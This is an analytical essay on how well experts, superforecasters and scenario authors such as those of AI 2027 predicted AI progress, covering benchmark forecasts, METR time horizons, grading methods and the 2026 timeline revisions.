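| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favor the experts by 65 to 1. But models from the same few companies produced all four. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, the combined evidence favors the experts by about 5 to 1, and with 0.8 by about 3 to 1, so it is not decisive.

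Even those figures may overstate how well the experts forecast. If the probabilities for the three benchmarks are chances of a score *at least* as high as the real one, a forecaster who predicted perfect scores on all three would have given each a probability of 100%. Such figures show who was less surprised by how high the scores went. To tell who forecast better, the evaluator has to score the whole distributions, for example with the CRPS.

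Across all 38 questions, the experts had no clear lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that luck could easily produce. Experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they are generally optimistic about the technology they work on, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

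Members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to narrowly beat the no-change method but not the trend method.

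### The institute's current panel

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. Every group's median was between 3 and 3.5 hours, and the median expert expected growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure for Mythos that already covered nearly nine tenths of that growth, measured in doublings.

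In November, Naam published a version of METR's chart that puts the same model at 4 hours. If that figure is correct, the record has passed every group's median, but the miss would be only about 0.2 doublings, well within METR's measurement error. Todd's index-based estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best autumn models would make the miss more than three doublings. The panel could turn out to have been roughly right or badly wrong, depending on whether METR publishes an 80% horizon for those models in time.

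The panel missed more clearly on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming-contest problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median forecast was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. A gap this large can come from a small error in timing, because scores move quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. On a benchmark that climbs from 10% to 90% in a year along an S-curve, going from 14% to 33% takes about three months.

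### Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that is easier to score because it included percentiles. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that the longest at the end of the year would have a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

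She may have judged herself too harshly. A bell curve through her percentiles has a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings and puts the chance of a record of 16 hours or more at 76%. Mythos reached "at least 16 hours" in May, a level she had thought likely for December. That suggests she underestimated how fast the record would grow, but it doesn't show that the final record will fall outside her range. METR's old tasks could not show that either, because their results are unreliable above 16 hours.

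She had also answered AI Digest's yearly AI forecasting survey for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey helps to track whether events are following something like the *AI 2027* view. Her least accurate answer was on AI companies' annualised revenue, which she expected to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but which reached about $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, since another estimate puts revenue at the end of 2024 at $6.4 billion. If that estimate is right, her growth factor would have led to about $24 billion, reducing her error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 1.3.

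### The first checks of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains many checkable predictions. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that specific hypotheses are useful to think through, even though vague ones are more likely to come true. He added that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. A forecaster who bases a scenario on his median should expect events to happen later than the scenario predicts about half the time.

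An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially all the events *AI 2027* placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best score was 82%. The review called this a delay of about one month, but a reader pointed out that *AI 2027* was published only on 3 April. If the predictions were due by the end of August, five months of predicted progress took six months, which is 83% of the predicted pace. If they were due at the start of August, four months of predicted progress took six, which is 67%.

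The benchmark score was a poor way to judge the scenario's forecast. OpenAI later found that some of the benchmark's tests were faulty, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only about 84%, slightly less than the scenario had predicted.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, too early to refute the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve, although critics claimed that it did. On METR's old suite, the time horizon had risen by 1.30 doublings in the five and a half months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time, the curve implies 1.39 doublings over that period. A steady four-month doubling implies 1.35, and no time-horizon measurement can detect a difference of 0.04 doublings.

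With a spread of one doubling, those two curves take about 17 months, until the summer of 2026, to separate enough for expected evidence of 10 to 1. By then the steady curve is at 19 hours and the accelerating one at about 85, both above the old suite's ceiling.

GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours did count against a bolder expectation. Greenblatt had described arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have produced a horizon of eight hours by August. Again with a spread of one doubling, the result is about 4 to 1 in favour of a rival who expected the historical doubling time of 210 days to continue from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had involved no very large jumps.

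The scenario's later horizons look much too high. According to Naam, its authors' chart had AI systems doing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, the highest available, is more than three doublings below that. Naam finds an even larger gap, more than 100-fold, between the chart and the tasks agents complete inside AI companies. He acknowledges that the scenario's authors had warned of a gap between benchmark tasks and real ones.

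### What a grade of pace measures

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that overall progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

An evaluator can calculate such a grade in two ways. One is to divide the actual progress by the progress predicted for the same date. The other is to divide the time the scenario took to reach today's level by the time that has actually passed. The results can differ unless the forecast is a straight line. Suppose a scenario has one doubling in the first six months and two in the next six, but the real figure goes through only one and a half doublings in that year. The first method gives 50%. The scenario reached one and a half doublings after seven and a half months, so the second method gives 63%.

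Neither version accounts for how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people each predicted eight doublings in two years, and the actual number was six. Both get a grade of 75%. But if the first person's forecast had a standard deviation of half a doubling and the second's had one of two doublings, the second gave the actual result about 450 times as much probability. A probability score would reflect this difference.

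A grade also means little without the rival's grade. A sceptic who had predicted four doublings when six occurred would get 150%, but he would have missed by two doublings, just as the forecasters with 75% did. Progress ran at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so anyone who had expected between 30% and 100% of that pace was closer than the scenario.

The overall figure of 65% also depends on which measures are averaged. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later overtook it, while the authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up research reached only 17%. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction made up much of the average, although the scenario's most important claim was about AI speeding up research.

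The grade can't be reliably converted into a new date, because the pace may change. At a constant 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 37 months. But *AI 2027* predicted acceleration. If that is right, the pace will not stay at 65%, and if it is wrong, events may fall further behind the scenario than they would at a constant 65%.

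### The forecasts of 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines slightly again and changed its model, which until then had used METR's time horizon to estimate when coding would become fully automated.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which they estimated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They would count this milestone as reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August,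 the group's earliest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, who gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The group deserves credit for publishing the number that counts against it. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%. If a rival had said 40%, the result would have favoured the rival by more than 10 to 1. However, the 1.7 figure depends on METR's argument for AI's 80% share, which is largely redacted. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that METR's report was missing too much.

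Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping their model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later. This filtering is correct if the model is sound and one of its unlikely runs is coming true, but a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a reader was 90% confident in the model and 10% confident in another account that had put the chance of such a speed-up at 40%. After METR's report, the reader should be at most about 47% confident in the model.

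The group also tried simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement counts for less because several of the methods extrapolate from recent figures from Anthropic or its staff. The group looked for what had gone wrong with its model but could not reach strong conclusions.

Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought that the update was in the right direction but went too far, and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that people were making up for not having updated earlier. Three revisions in 2026 all brought the dates forward, which weakly supports his complaint. A forecaster who used each piece of evidence fully should rarely see every revision go the same way, but if earlier and later were equally likely each time, three revisions would do so a quarter of the time.

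The outcome at the end of 2027 will do little to decide between him and the authors. If they give the milestone 60% and he gives it 40%, either outcome favours one side by only 1.5 to 1. Other forecasts from that month are even harder to score. Christiano, who had bet on gradual progress in the Olympiad exchange, spoke of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Nobody can score that forecast unless he gives a probability.

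### Does short-run accuracy carry over to the long run?

Forecasters who do well over a year or two might also be the ones to trust about 2050. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters kept their lead over several years of geopolitical questions. This suggests that forecasting well takes more than luck, at least on short-term questions about world affairs. For AI, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, argued that the many milestones the researchers expected within ten years would show which experts were reliable. It added that long-run progress in many technologies has been impressively regular, so someone who forecasts the trend well now may continue to do so.

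Learning which causes a forecaster identified correctly and which he missed can be even more useful for judging later years than knowing his scores. After the 2023 results, Steinhardt compared the causes of the improvement on MATH with those he had listed in advance. He had named most of them and got their sizes roughly right, but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

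The 2022 tournament provides the main evidence on the other side. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the long-run risks, so picking them out would not have given the institute a different answer about 2100. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody knows which view of 2100 is right.

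The test could also have missed a real connection. Suppose the true correlation between participants' skill and their estimates of a risk is 0.3, and luck accounts for four fifths of the variation in short-run scores. An evaluator should then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 participants, a standard significance test would usually miss a correlation that small.

I think the choice of questions in the sample matters more than their number. Many of the tournament's short-run questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which is why predicting no change did so well. The dispute about AI in 2050 is over whether something unprecedented will happen, and a good record in a stable period is little evidence of who would foresee that. Forecasting skill also does not carry over reliably from one subject to another. The superforecasters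 had earned their reputation mostly in geopolitics, and AI progress surprised them more than it did the other groups.

Even the direction of a forecaster's errors can change, as Lifland's record shows. His forecast for MATH in 2022 was far too low, his scenario predicted progress that was too fast for 2025, and by his own account his model of August 2026 predicted progress that was too slow.

The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who were accurate by 2025 are also accurate after eight years. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.
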